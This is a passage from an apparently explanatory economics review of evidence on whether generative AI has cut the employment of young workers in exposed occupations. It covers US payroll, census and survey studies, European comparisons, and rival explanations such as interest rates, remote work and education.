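The strict rule keeps only firms that have at least ten workers of that age every month and whose monthly headcounts in each quintile add up to at least 100. The minimal rule requires only one worker. Under the strict rule, the estimate for the most exposed quintile shrank by more than half between releases and is no longer statistically significant.

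Besides adding new months of data, the researchers had improved how they matched ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in some missing job titles. These corrections affected the regression more than the simple gap, probably because the regression uses counts within individual firms, which can be small. If a firm has four young workers in exposed jobs, moving one to another quintile changes that count by a quarter. In a total of several hundred thousand people, many such corrections cancel out.

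Within firms, the effect does not grow steadily with exposure. The second most exposed quintile did worse than the most exposed, which had done worst without firm controls. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile is also much smaller than the 18-point difference across occupations. This suggests that a good part of that difference comes from some firms growing more than others, although the regression also covers a different set of firms.

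### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. The researchers counted a hire when a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after not being on it the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a firm's payroll. They totaled hires and separations over twelve months and divided each total by employment at the start of the period.

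Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so departures cannot explain the gap, which opened because hiring fell more in the exposed occupations. Employers find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone. But the two rates affect each other, since a firm that loses fewer people has fewer posts to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Hyman and colleagues' study of Californian unemployment claims, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

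A general hiring slowdown could produce part of this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter the labour market at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring then. The researchers find a similar gap in occupations that mostly don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, so a slowdown is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Automation, knowledge and pay

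The researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude (automating use) from those in which they mostly work with it (complementary use). They jointly estimated the effects of automating, complementary and overall use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 points lower for each standard deviation of automating use, a typical difference between occupations. Complementary use made no significant difference for this group, but was associated with 2.4 points more growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

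The age pattern fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff. Newer data from the index gave a similar estimate for automating use, −8.4 points, but the pattern was mixed when the researchers ranked occupations by complementary use alone. Anthropic also collected all the usage data after employment had begun to diverge, so some employers may have automated tasks because they were already short of junior staff.

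Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. To examine this, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations with high codified scores, and faster for older workers in occupations with high tacit scores.

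The result for codified knowledge is no longer significant once the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation. This is unsurprising, because they defined codified knowledge in their instructions to the model partly as what people learn through education. The result for tacit knowledge remains significant with the same control.

Unlike employment, base pay diverged little between more and less exposed occupations. Average pay could hide a fall in pay if firms stopped hiring low-paid beginners, so the researchers looked separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to change pay, or AI may have pushed it both up and down. ADP's base-pay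 figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Does the sample represent the country?

Keeping only firms that appear every month favours successful ones. Employment in the main sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls outside farming. If the researchers include firms that joined or left ADP, employment falls by 3.7%, partly because the set of clients changes. The gap between exposed and other young workers is similar in both samples. This is not conclusive for start-ups, because few firms in ADP's sample have fewer than ten employees.

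The handling of missing job titles affects the size of the result more than its direction. Earlier versions of the study dropped workers without a title, while the latest fills in some of the missing titles. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile is then 12% below its November 2022 level, compared with 8% below if no titles are filled in. The researchers conclude that the method does not drive their findings. That is fair for the overall pattern, but filling in titles makes the decline in this quintile 50% larger.

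The ADP data differ most from the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual Census Bureau household survey. In the ACS, employment of young workers from 2022 to 2024 grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed (95% range for the difference, −5.5 to +1.1). In the ADP data, it grew 13.2 points less. Restricting the ACS to full-time employees like those in ADP makes almost no difference.

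| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share, ADP | Gap in ACS (points) | Gap in ADP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

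In professional services, information and finance, where AI use is common, the two sources agree closely. ADP has too many young workers from this sector, but that explains little of the overall discrepancy. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the ACS shares changes their average only from about −12.6 to −10.9 points. Most of the disagreement is in schools, hospitals and public offices.

Some of the difference between the ACS and ADP results may come from the ACS itself. The Census Bureau changed its estimates of immigration in 2024, which altered how many people each respondent represents, and it advises against comparing totals across years. A simple count of respondents gives a gap of −4.7 points, still only about a third of ADP's. Applying the 19% figure to all young Americans would therefore be a mistake, though a large decline in exposed office jobs looks well supported.

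Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". Exposed occupations differ from other occupations in their sensitivity to interest rates, their trends before ChatGPT and the education of their workers, and the employment gap shrinks when the researchers control for education. They cannot check whether the gap is wider at firms that use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities. Instead, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most use, and by less elsewhere. States with heavy use also have more technology firms, so this is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

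### Permanent contracts in France

A similar age pattern appears in France, which has different employment law. In October 2026, France's central bank published a study of hiring conducted with a research laboratory at the business school HEC. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, the number of people aged 21 to 29 starting permanent contracts has fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap of 20.8 percentage points is smaller in older age groups.

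The same calculation as for ADP gives a shortfall of 1 − 0.717 ÷ 0.925, or about 22%. But this shortfall is in hiring, while the ADP shortfall is in the number of people employed. Suppose a firm has 100 young permanent employees, and each year 30 leave and are replaced. If hires and departures both fall by 28%, the firm still has 100. In *Generative AI*, the central bank's account of the study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that contract terminations have also fallen. They find no significant difference in total employment between firms that report intensive AI use and other firms.

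The French figures therefore support the ADP finding that the change appears in hiring, but they do not show that young people's employment has fallen by anywhere near a fifth. They also cover only permanent contracts, so an employer who started hiring beginners on temporary contracts instead would add to the decline without hiring fewer people.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. A figure like this measures jobs lost to AI only if more and less exposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI, and if the young people affected did not find permanent work in another occupation.

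### Higher earnings in exposed occupations

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found a more encouraging result using the US household survey. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in Anthropic's data on Claude use, and treated occupations above the median as exposed. Their data cover January 2010 to August 2025.

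An ordinary difference-in-differences gave exposed workers about $96 more a week, in 2010 prices, and 1.2 points more unemployment. But the event study showed that unemployment in the two groups had already been diverging before ChatGPT, so the researchers turned to synthetic difference-in-differences. This method builds a comparison for each exposed occupation out of a weighted mix of less exposed ones, choosing the weights ω to minimise

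Σₜ (Yₜ − Σⱼ ωⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the months before ChatGPT. Yₜ is the exposed occupation's outcome in month t and Yⱼₜ is the outcome in less exposed occupation j. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose weekly pay in an exposed occupation rose from $1,000 to $1,040 before ChatGPT. Over the same period, it rose from $900 to $920 in one less exposed occupation and from $1,100 to $1,160 in another. The average of these two also rose from $1,000 to $1,040, so synthetic difference-in-differences can match the exposed occupation by giving each half the weight. The method also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict later outcomes in the comparison occupations, then estimates a difference-in-differences with both sets of weights.

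On average, exposed occupations gained about $89 a week in pay, and unemployment rose by only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues interpret this as AI making workers more productive and employers paying more for them. The method accounts for differences that were visible before November 2022, but not for anything new that raised pay in exposed occupations afterwards.

The unemployment result, like SIEPR's unemployment figures, is compatible with the ADP study, but the earnings result is harder to reconcile with it. Having fewer low-paid beginners raises average pay only slightly. If a tenth of an occupation's workers were young people earning $900 a week and the rest earned $1,500, cutting the young share to 9% would raise the average by $6. ADP's figures leave out commissions and overtime, which could have grown, but among people who stayed in their jobs, base pay rose more slowly in exposed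 occupations.

A change in the survey may account for part of the gain in exposed occupations' earnings. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that. Since then, it has recorded each of the top 3% of earners as earning that group's average. The sharp rise in exposed occupations' earnings came in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it.

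Exposed occupations pay more, so a larger share of their workers earned more than the old limit of $2,884. Suppose 8% of workers in exposed occupations and 2% in the others were above the limit, and that those above it earned $3,884 on average. The new rule alone would raise recorded average pay by $80 in the first group and $20 in the second. The difference is $60, or about $40 in 2010 prices, which is nearly half of the estimated $89 effect. Applying the old limit to every month would show how much of the effect remains.

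## Ruling out interest rates, the pandemic, remote work and education

Several things besides AI changed for young office workers after 2020. Firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, borrowing became more expensive, many people kept working from home, and new graduates had spent part of their studies in lockdown. Any of these could have reduced hiring into office jobs, which also have the highest AI exposure scores.

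Researchers often test a rival explanation by measuring how strongly it applies to each occupation and adding that measure to the regression as a control. The estimate then comes from comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but depend about equally on, say, interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with the ADP payroll data. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

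| Control | Difference in growth (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | −25.1 to −9.5 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and graduates together | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

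Only the control for education changes the estimate much. But a control removes the effect of another cause only as well as it measures that cause, so researchers have also looked at when the decline began and whether it appears in other countries.

### Signs of decline before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have replaced staff with AI as quickly as the ADP data would require. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's model to other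 companies' software only that March and did not release its corporate version until August.

A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it neither hires nor dismisses anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. The 26–30 group stays the same size because the people who turn 26 replace those who turn 31. Stable employment among older workers is therefore weaker evidence against a general slump than it seems. Still, the ADP gap also appears in jobs that mostly don't require a degree.

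Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that unemployment insurance claims also began to change before ChatGPT's release. Workers in exposed occupations are normally 20% to 80% less likely to claim than workers in less exposed ones. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, and it disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers then let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. A separate term for exposure after ChatGPT had been large and highly significant without the interest rate, but once the rate was included, the term was no longer significant and explained almost none of the remaining variation. A study that compares outcomes before and after November 2022 can therefore easily attribute the effects of higher interest rates to AI. But the rate never went above about 2.5% between 2015,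 when the data begin, and early 2022, and it stayed around 4% or higher from ChatGPT's release to the end of the data in October 2025. Because high rates largely coincide with the period after ChatGPT, their effects are hard to separate in the regression.

Unemployment claims also miss graduates who have never had a job. Frank and colleagues therefore used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to follow people who graduated between 2017 and 2024. Those who graduated from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gaps opened months or even a year before ChatGPT was released. This timing is harder to reconcile with an AI explanation, because these graduates are the same kind of young worker as those in the ADP study. Something other than AI started the decline, though AI could have added to it later.

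### Do interest rates affect exposed jobs more?

Higher interest rates can explain the gap only if they reduce employment more in exposed jobs than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that they do, because exposed jobs are more common in sectors they consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more sharply than those for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

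Both sides cite a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner on how US monetary policy affects different kinds of work. Iscenko and Curto Millet conclude from it that people whose tasks are easy to automate suffer more when interest rates rise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They used the same study's estimates for each occupation and found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction jobs, for example, are highly sensitive to rates but have low AI exposure. When they split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs fell behind in both halves.

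The Stanford researchers acknowledge that these estimates come from before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. A software start-up that depended on investors' money in 2022 might have been far more sensitive to interest rates than the estimates suggest. Later years provide better evidence against interest rates as the whole explanation, because rates stopped rising in 2023 and then fell, while the ADP gap kept widening until June 2026.

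Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded in their reply that when they compared jobs within the same firm, the decline for young workers became significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI, which fits the argument that firms could not have reorganised around AI by mid-2023. The headline shortfall of 19%, which starts in November 2022, therefore includes a year or more of decline that AI probably did not cause alone.

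### Hiring in US Census data

Official US records confirm that employment of young workers fell in industries exposed to AI. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used Census Bureau data that link employers to their employees and ranked combinations of state and industry by AI exposure. Tucker found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12%, after regression adjustment, over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

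The number of young employees fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is calculated as a share of young employees, and there were fewer of them. For example, a firm that has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it later has 80 and hires 32, the rate is still 40%, although it hires a fifth fewer people. The immediate drop is hard to attribute to the use of AI, because most firms had barely tried it. Either employers hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else reduced hiring at about the same time.

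To remove the effects of problems that hit whole industries, Tucker also estimated triple differences, which add a comparison with older workers. Suppose employment in exposed industries falls by 12% for young workers and 2% for older ones, while in other industries it falls by 1% for both. The young did 10 points worse than the old in exposed industries and no worse elsewhere, so the triple difference is −10 points. In Tucker's estimates, the trends in employment, hiring and separations shifted somewhat around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. But hiring of young workers still fell abruptly relative to that of older workers when ChatGPT came out.

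Tucker found that exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. A quarter of the 12% is 3 percentage points, which would leave at least 9 for AI and everything else. Tucker mentions remote work and rising education among the possible causes of the earlier shifts.

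### Sweden's seven-month gap

Sweden offers a cleaner test of timing because its central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used 4.6 million job advertisements to estimate a separate effect for each date:

ln(adsᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁(PostRBₜ × Highᵢ) + β₂(PostGPTₜ × Highᵢ) + εᵢₜ

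The outcome is the logarithm of the number of advertisements for occupation i in month t. PostRBₜ is 1 from April 2022, PostGPTₜ is 1 from December 2022, and Highᵢ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. αᵢ and γₜ are occupation and month fixed effects. From April to November 2022 only β₁ applies, so it measures how far advertisements for the most exposed occupations fell relative to the others after the first rate rise. From December 2022 both coefficients apply, and β₂ measures any further relative fall.

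The estimates were −0.127 for β₁ and −0.062 for β₂, which means advertisements for exposed occupations fell about 12% relative to others after the rate rise and a further 6% after ChatGPT. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the 95% range for the second runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 1%, so ChatGPT's effect could have been as large as that of the rate rise.

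The result also depends on the choice of exposure score. The main estimates use the DAIOE index, which covers a broader range of AI abilities than the Eloundou score. The table gives the coefficients in log points, with and without a separate time trend for exposed occupations.

| Exposure score and specification | After the rate rise | Further change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| DAIOE | −12.7 | −6.2 |
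| DAIOE with trend | −6.8 | +1.8 |
| Eloundou | −2.2 | −9.6 |
| Eloundou with trend | +2.9 | −2.8 |

With the Eloundou score, the significant fall comes after ChatGPT's release rather than after the interest rate rise, even though the two scores put 85% of occupations in the same quartile. None of the coefficients is significant once the regression includes a trend.

There is also reason to doubt that interest rates caused the first fall. Lodefalk and colleagues compared advertisements in the three months before the rate rise with those from May to November 2022, and found no relationship between an occupation's AI exposure and how much its advertisements fell. The estimate of −12.7 uses the whole period since January 2020 as its baseline, so it may partly reflect changes during the pandemic. The second coefficient can't be attributed to AI alone, because the Riksbank kept raising rates until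 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. The seven-month gap between the first rate rise and ChatGPT's release can show which change began first, but not how much each contributed once both were under way.

### Young workers in Sweden and Finland

Lodefalk and colleagues used Swedish register data to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. The table shows percentage changes in the most exposed quarter of occupations relative to the rest.

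| Age | Average after ChatGPT | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| 26–30 | 0.0 | −4.9 |
| 31–34 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 41–49 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 50 and over | +1.0 | +1.3 |

The average is small for the youngest because nearly all of their decline came late. Their coefficient was still slightly positive in the second half of 2023, fell to −2.9% in early 2024 and reached −5.5% a year later. Lodefalk and colleagues later put the decline at 4.9% to 5.8% and attributed most of it to reduced hiring.

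The study fails its pre-trend tests for every age group. With millions of observations, such tests can detect differences too small to matter, so the direction of the earlier trends is more informative. For the youngest workers, the trend before 2022 was very slightly upward, so extending it would not explain the later fall. For workers over 50, exposed employment was already rising steadily, and if that trend had continued, it would have produced a gain of 1.9% by 2025. The observed gain was only 1.3%, so it is poor evidence that AI helps older workers.

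The researchers also tried a placebo date, pretending that ChatGPT came out in July 2022 to check whether the decline had begun before AI. Young workers' relative employment dipped by 1.3% in the second half of 2022, recovered in 2023 and fell sharply only in 2024. This counts against an immediate effect of the first rate rise. But the placebo adds little to the original event study, which measures each half-year against the same baseline and gives the same coefficients whatever the assumed start date.

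A more serious problem is how the study assigns occupations. Up to 2023, it takes a worker's occupation from that year's register, but for 2024 and 2025 it uses the 2023 register or an earlier one. A graduate who became a programmer in 2024 may therefore be listed under a student job or have no occupation listed. The share of people without an occupation code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, and Lodefalk and colleagues say this explains part of the fall in their raw counts.

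Listing graduates under the jobs they held as students seems more likely to make the estimated effect larger than smaller, contrary to the paper's argument. Suppose a company employs ten young programmers and ten young warehouse workers. In 2024 two programmers turn 26, and the company replaces them with two graduates whom the register still lists as shop assistants. The data now show eight young people in exposed jobs and twelve in others, although the company still employs ten young programmers and ten young warehouse workers. Such errors would begin in 2024, grow over time and mostly affect people under 30, as the estimated decline does. Repeating the analysis with newer occupation registers would show how much of the estimated decline is real.

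Finland shows no such decline. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) followed about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month in the national income register until September 2025. It used the Eloundou score and the same within-firm regression as the ADP study. If anything, employment of workers in their twenties grew slightly more in exposed jobs. The regression covers only firms with at least ten workers of the relevant age in every month, so it provides little evidence about small employers.

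In 2025, 37% of employed Finns used generative AI at work, up from 20% the year before, so low use is not an obvious explanation for the difference between Finland and Sweden. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure score, but their estimate barely changed. They suggest that the two countries may differ in vocational training or hiring practices. If outdated occupation codes produced part of the Swedish decline, the real difference between the countries is smaller.

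Norway's results are closer to Finland's. In *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026), Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono use data going back to 2015 and report that their estimates for young workers are too small to be statistically significant. They do see a tendency for occupations exposed to AI to become harder to enter.

The Finnish result counts against other explanations as well as AI, because Finland also had higher interest rates, a pandemic and a shift to remote work. Anyone proposing a cause that should apply in every rich country has to explain why exposed jobs for young Finns did not suffer.

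### The pandemic and bounds on earlier trends

Exposed occupations fared better than others in 2020, partly because many people could do them from home. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by about 17 more points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction after overhiring would have stopped once relative employment returned to normal.

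That is a good argument against overhiring as the whole explanation, but the decline did not speed up, on average, after ChatGPT's release. Between mid-2020 and the release, employment in exposed jobs fell by an average of about 0.45 points a month relative to the least exposed jobs. Since then it has fallen by about 0.4 points a month. AI could have started reducing employment as the correction for overhiring was ending, but a single slow-moving cause could also have produced the decline both before and after the release.

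In 2023 the econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a way to calculate how much an earlier trend could matter. An event-study coefficient is the true effect plus δₜ, the difference between the groups that would have existed at date t without AI. Parallel trends assumes that δₜ stays at zero after the event. Rambachan and Roth instead let it change in each period, but by no more than M̄ times its largest change before the event:

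|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest change between neighbouring periods before the event)

Setting M̄ = 0 assumes parallel trends. With M̄ = 1, the groups may drift apart in each later period by as much as they did in the earlier period when they drifted most. Baker and colleagues used M̄ = 1 in the Medicaid study.

Suppose an event study gives coefficients of +1 point in 2020, +3 in 2021, 0 in 2022 (the baseline), −4 in 2023, −9 in 2024 and −15 in 2025. The largest year-to-year change up to 2022 is 3 points, from 2021 to 2022. With M̄ = 1, the allowance is 3 points in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 9 in 2025.

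| Year | Estimate | Range with M̄ = 0.5 | With M̄ = 1 | With M̄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −4 | −5.5 to −2.5 | −7 to −1 | −10 to +2 |
| 2024 | −9 | −12 to −6 | −15 to −3 | −21 to +3 |
| 2025 | −15 | −19.5 to −10.5 | −24 to −6 | −33 to +3 |

The range for 2025 first reaches zero when M̄ is 15 ÷ 9, or about 1.7, which is the breakdown value. Someone who rejects the finding has to believe that the groups would have drifted apart every year at 1.7 times the fastest earlier rate. Sampling error widens the ranges in a real study, so the breakdown value is lower.

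Lodefalk and colleagues applied the method to Swedish job advertisements. Their average estimate after ChatGPT's release was −16.9 log points relative to February 2020, which is clearly significant if parallel trends hold. But the breakdown value was only 0.25, meaning that a drift a quarter as large as the worst one before the event would make the result inconclusive. They have not yet reported such bounds for the more important employment results.

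By a rough calculation from the ADP data, a decline would remain even if one more shift as large as the pandemic's 13 points had happened after 2022. The gap of 18 points would become a range from −31 to −5, depending on the shift's direction. But if relative employment had kept drifting down as it did from mid-2020 to late 2022, it would have fallen by about 19 points by June 2026 without any effect of AI. Critics therefore need a cause that persisted for six years. Remote work and education are better candidates than overhiring and interest rates, neither of which fits that well.

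### Remote work

Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are rarely in the office, so employers with remote staff may prefer experienced recruits. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they included both remote work and AI exposure in the regression, remote work still predicted a decline in early-career hiring, but the AI coefficient became much smaller and was often indistinguishable from zero.

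Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that New York Fed research links jobs people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI, so part of that figure could reflect AI's effects.

In the ADP data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points when they used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two studies use different data and define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and advertisements and use a seniority rating for each role, while the ADP study uses age.

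Another reason for the disagreement may be that few occupations are highly exposed to AI but hard to do remotely, or the reverse. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists have fairly high exposure but mostly cannot work remotely. Therapists, lawyers and sales managers often can, and have relatively low exposure. A regression with both variables depends heavily on such cases, so a small change in how researchers classify them can shift the estimated effect from one variable to the other. But remote work alone can't explain two findings about jobs that mostly can't be done remotely. In the ADP data, young workers in the more exposed of these jobs did worse. In Sweden, advertisements for the exposed ones fell by about 21% relative to others after ChatGPT's release, with no further fall among remote-friendly jobs.

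Remote work may also have led firms to adopt AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimated that an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of a firm's job advertisements offering remote work in 2021 and 2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 points. The effect was 0.7 points when comparing occupations within the same firm. Firms that choose remote work may also be more inclined to adopt new technology, so Schubert used instruments for remote work. The main one is how much a firm competes for staff with other firms that are likely to offer remote work, which puts pressure on it to do the same.

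The instrument could fail if places with many such competitors also adopted AI faster for other reasons. Schubert controls for firms' earlier technology skills and their suitability for AI, and gets similar results with an instrument based on pre-pandemic commuting times. Schubert suggests that remote work pushed firms to invest in digital systems and technical staff, which later made AI easier to introduce. Mentions of AI in advertisements measure official plans better than everyday use, so the effect on use could be larger or smaller.

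This complicates any regression that includes both causes. Suppose two occupations have the same exposure score, but 40% of firms use AI in the one that went remote and 20% in the other. If AI reduces junior hiring by 10% at firms that use it, junior hiring falls by 4% in the first occupation and 2% in the second. Because the exposure scores are equal, the regression would attribute the extra 2 points to remote work, even though AI caused them and remote work may only have led more firms to adopt it.

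In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form machines could read. If so, it would make little sense to divide the decline into shares due to remote work and AI, because each made the other's effect larger.

### Education as a confounder or a channel

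Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the ADP estimate from −17.9 to −9.1 points. Among the larger set of firms present since 2021, the estimate shrinks from −19.3 to −5.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. How to interpret this depends on why graduate occupations did badly. The table below uses invented figures for the percentage change in young workers' employment.

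| | Few graduates | Many graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure score | 0 | −10 |
| High exposure score | −10 | −20 |

Suppose 80% of young workers with high exposure scores are in graduate occupations, compared with 20% of those with low scores. Suppose also that employment falls by 18% in the high-exposure group and 2% in the low-exposure group. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 10.

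These four numbers are consistent with two explanations. In the first, lockdowns left graduates with weaker skills and employers hired fewer of them everywhere. Education is then a confounder, and the effect of AI is the smaller figure of 10 points. In the second, AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, and the exposure score captures this only partly. AI then also caused the additional losses in graduate occupations, and controlling for education removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

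Economists usually warn against controlling for something that the treatment has changed. If AI reduces vacancies and fewer vacancies reduce employment, a control for vacancies would hide AI's effect. The ADP study avoids this mistake by using graduate shares from 2017, which AI cannot have altered. But the share of graduates may be a second measure of exposure to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. The true effect could still lie outside that range, because a cause that the control does not measure could bias both estimates.

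The comparison is also limited because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain no graduate profession with low AI exposure. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment fell overall and differed little by exposure. A problem affecting all graduates could explain this, but so could an AI effect that reaches nearly all graduate jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% are graduates, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. Poorer university teaching cannot easily explain this gap, which is visible up to age 30.

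Evidence from university courses suggests that AI has not made taught knowledge less valuable. Frank and colleagues used millions of syllabi to measure how much of what students learned overlaps with what language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had learned more of this overlapping material found their first job faster, and they earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. However, the syllabi stop in 2017, and the pay figures are estimates by Revelio Labs. The study also compares graduates with each other, so those with exposed skills could have done better than the rest even if the total number of jobs for graduates fell.

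Schooling lost to lockdowns and AI would both affect the newest workers most, so comparing age groups doesn't show which is the cause. Following people by year of birth might. If lost schooling is the cause, the cohorts that went through it should keep doing worse as they pass 25, and later cohorts should do better. If employers are using AI to do beginners' work, each new cohort should have difficulty at the entry level.

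## Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

An exposure score is the same for every programmer, whatever tools the employer provides. If AI is the reason young programmers find fewer jobs, the losses should be larger at firms that use it than at similar firms that don't. Researchers with data on adoption can check this, and they can compare people in the same occupation at different firms, which makes remote work or a surplus of graduates less likely to distort the result.

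The drawback of this comparison is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and larger firms do so more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. In a European Central Bank survey, almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 60% of those with fewer than ten, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026).

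Firm fixed effects remove the difference in size between adopters and other firms, but selection into adoption still biases the comparison if adopters would have grown at a different rate without AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that the median US adopter in their data had expanded its staff by 6.0% in the year before it began paying for AI, compared with 1.6% a year at firms that never did. If both rates continued and AI had no effect, a simple comparison would overstate AI's effect on growth by 4.4 percentage points a year. The bias can also go the other way, for instance if struggling firms buy AI to cut costs.

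### Danish workplaces up to the end of 2024

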